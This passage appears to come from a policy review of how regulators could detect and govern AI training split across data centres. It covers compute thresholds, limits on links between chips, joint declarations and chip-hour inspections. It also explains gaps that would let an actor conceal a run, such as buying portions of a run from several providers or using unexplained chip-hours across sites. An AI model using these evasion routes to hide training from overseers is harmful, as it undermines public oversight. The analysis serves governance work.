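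The companies would compare a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines with three thresholds, without having to read anyone's code or data. A job above all three counts as training, while one above one or two counts as possible training and may get a closer look. Since the aim is to find parts of larger runs, the threshold for a single job has to be far below the legal one. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations where the law sets 10²⁶. The lower threshold would cover Hyperdimensional's example of a customer who buys a quarter of a run from each of four companies, because each quarter of a 10²⁶-operation run would be 25 times that threshold.

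Lawful customers would face false alarms, because a large weather simulation or a busy chatbot could exceed one of the thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider missing a training run worse than raising a false alarm. Customers might also object to a central record of how much computing they buy. So few customers buy such large amounts that replacing their names with code numbers might not hide who they are.

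The scheme depends on fewer than ten companies being able to host frontier training, and on governments agreeing to share records across borders. Seferis and Fist see this coordination between governments as the main obstacle. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a run exchanged almost no data, but they thought this unlikely, partly because the experiments they knew of used only four small servers. Covenant-72B, a much larger model, has since been trained with up to 20 contributors and heavily compressed updates, so their argument is now weaker. Kryś and colleagues judge that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

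Public computing centres already know who their users are, because users have to apply for time. The centres could report large projects to the same body with little extra work.

### Limits on links

A regulator could also try to make the links between chips too slow for training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes limits outside the chip, such as a rule that data centres use slow cables, from limits built into the chip or its firmware. It warns that low-communication training undermines both. For example, a cap of 25 Gbps per site would not hinder the trillion-parameter run described earlier, which needs about 4 Gbps per site before the ring factor.

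Scher and Thiergart propose a far stricter limit. They would divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod but only 1 megabit (0.125 MB) per second in each direction to the outside. They based this on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which took 6.2 seconds per training step on pods of this size.

| Traffic in or out of one pod | MB per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 131,000 |
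| Low-communication training | 13.1 |
| Proposed limit | 0.125 |
| Text the pod receives when serving users | 0.085 |

The second row assumes that the pods exchange updates 100 times less often and that each update is 100 times smaller. Even then, training would take about 100 times as long under the limit, while the pod could still answer users in text. Scher and Thiergart's assumed 10,000-fold reduction in data sent was generous at the time and still looks safe, since Covenant-72B achieved a reduction of about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart also calculate that pipeline parallelism with hundredfold compression would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's original training.

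The speed limit would greatly hamper lawful users. Loading the Llama model into a pod would take 75 days at the permitted speed, so the pods would need a switch that occasionally allows fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours. Many pods might no longer be able to generate images or video. JUPITER would become about 190 isolated pods and could no longer run the large scientific simulations that need the whole machine.

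Limiting each site's outside connection would leave the machine intact but slow ordinary research. For example, a cap low enough to stop a site from exchanging 4 Gbps would block most of the Czech research network's normal traffic with GÉANT. Limits on links therefore make sense only under a treaty that bans large runs. Even then they would leave a gap, because Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future models may learn mainly from text written by other models, which a pod could generate despite slow links.

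Rahman rejects caps on internet connections because they would place an extreme burden on everyone else. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic but doubts this would catch a competent adversary, and Rahman does not recommend it. Kryś and colleagues would consider export controls on the networking equipment inside servers and on chips' memory speed. These controls would affect buyers of new hardware but not existing clusters.

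### Declarations and inspections

For an announced run, the most useful document would be a joint declaration that names the provider, lists the sites and their chips, estimates the total compute, and states who can order the run to stop.

Stopping a split run is harder than switching off one data centre. Kryś and colleagues worry most about future networks with no central coordinator, where nobody could shut a run down. A pooled run would have known operators, but asynchronous training continues when a site drops out. If one of eight governments stopped its machine, the others would still have seven eighths of the computing power. Switching off the synchroniser would stop the sites' copies of the model from being merged, but each site could keep training its own. The partners would therefore have to agree beforehand that every site will halt when a named authority orders it, although one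 false alarm could then idle all eight machines.

Inspectors could check a declaration by accounting for chip-hours. Each centre would log the jobs its chips ran, and inspectors would rerun a sample, as in the audits between partners. A machine with 24,000 chips has 57.6 million chip-hours in 100 days. If the log accounts for 97% of them, the remaining 3% would be enough for 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed EUROPA measured, well below the EU's threshold. Across eight such machines, the unexplained hours would be enough for 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to limit the unexplained hours across all the sites combined.

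Repeating a job requires access to its code, and often to the model. Rival governments would want this done in a data centre that both sides trust, and Scher and Thiergart think creating one could take years of collaboration. They describe a less intrusive method in which inspectors see the code once and record how much power the chips draw while running it. After that, the inspectors only check that the power use still matches. This would suit a centre that runs the same few models for months, but inspectors would need to see the code for every new type of job.

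MIRI would add short-notice inspections and legal protection for whistleblowers. Barnett points to the START nuclear treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust, but he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI today. Partners in a pooled run would need far less inspection, especially if they already audited one another's training.

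### Do compute thresholds survive?

When Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, the newsletter Import AI (2024) observed that much AI policy assumes a frontier built on "centralized blobs of compute". Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, goes further and doubts that lasting rules can rely on compute thresholds at all. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers. If lawmakers raise it, they miss newer models that achieve the same results with less compute. Split training could also let a developer conceal the full size of a run.

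When Ball wrote, he did not know whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chips. INTELLECT-1 and Google's mixed-chip tests have since shown that both are possible, at least on a small scale. But per-run thresholds still apply to such runs. Ball's point about efficiency is a more serious problem for these thresholds, and it would hold even if every run took place on one campus. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years.

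Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the opposing view. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even counting all their sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about large customers. The article also argues that laying fibre between sites would require visible construction, but low-communication training weakens this point because it can use existing links. The article cautions, however, that reinforcement learning may make split runs harder to monitor.

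Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful and the largest companies to stay ahead, because a split run needs at least as many chips as a run on a single campus. Epoch AI similarly forecasts that open projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, and attributes this to a shortage of chips rather than to the technology.

That forecast offers regulators limited reassurance, because the legal thresholds stay fixed as the frontier advances. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If the compute used in open runs grows fivefold a year, they will pass that threshold in about two years, regardless of how far they trail the frontier. The Commission would then have to decide who counts as the provider of a model trained by anonymous contributors.

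Heim and Pilz's argument fits best for states that cooperate openly, since public supercomputers are easy to find and their owners publish how many chips they have. But a watchlist of a dozen companies would miss a coalition whose members are each too small to be on it. Epoch AI's doubts about open projects don't apply, because the states already own their chips. The rules still don't make clear who must report the run and who can stop it. Lawmakers could fix this without new hardware by counting clusters that train together as one and requiring a joint declaration.

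How well compute rules work against secret projects depends largely on who runs them. A private group would have to buy or rent its chips from a few companies. Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against such groups but only moderately effective against states. A government can put chips in military sites and refuse to open them to inspectors, and Barnett warns that some governments might stockpile chips if they expected a ban. Ball's scepticism is most convincing here, because a regulator cannot enforce a threshold on chips it doesn't know about.

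Barnett would even restrict research that advances distributed training. That would affect a lot of legitimate work, including Google's research on keeping large runs going when chips fail. The restriction would also come late, because DiLoCo and many of its successors are already public.
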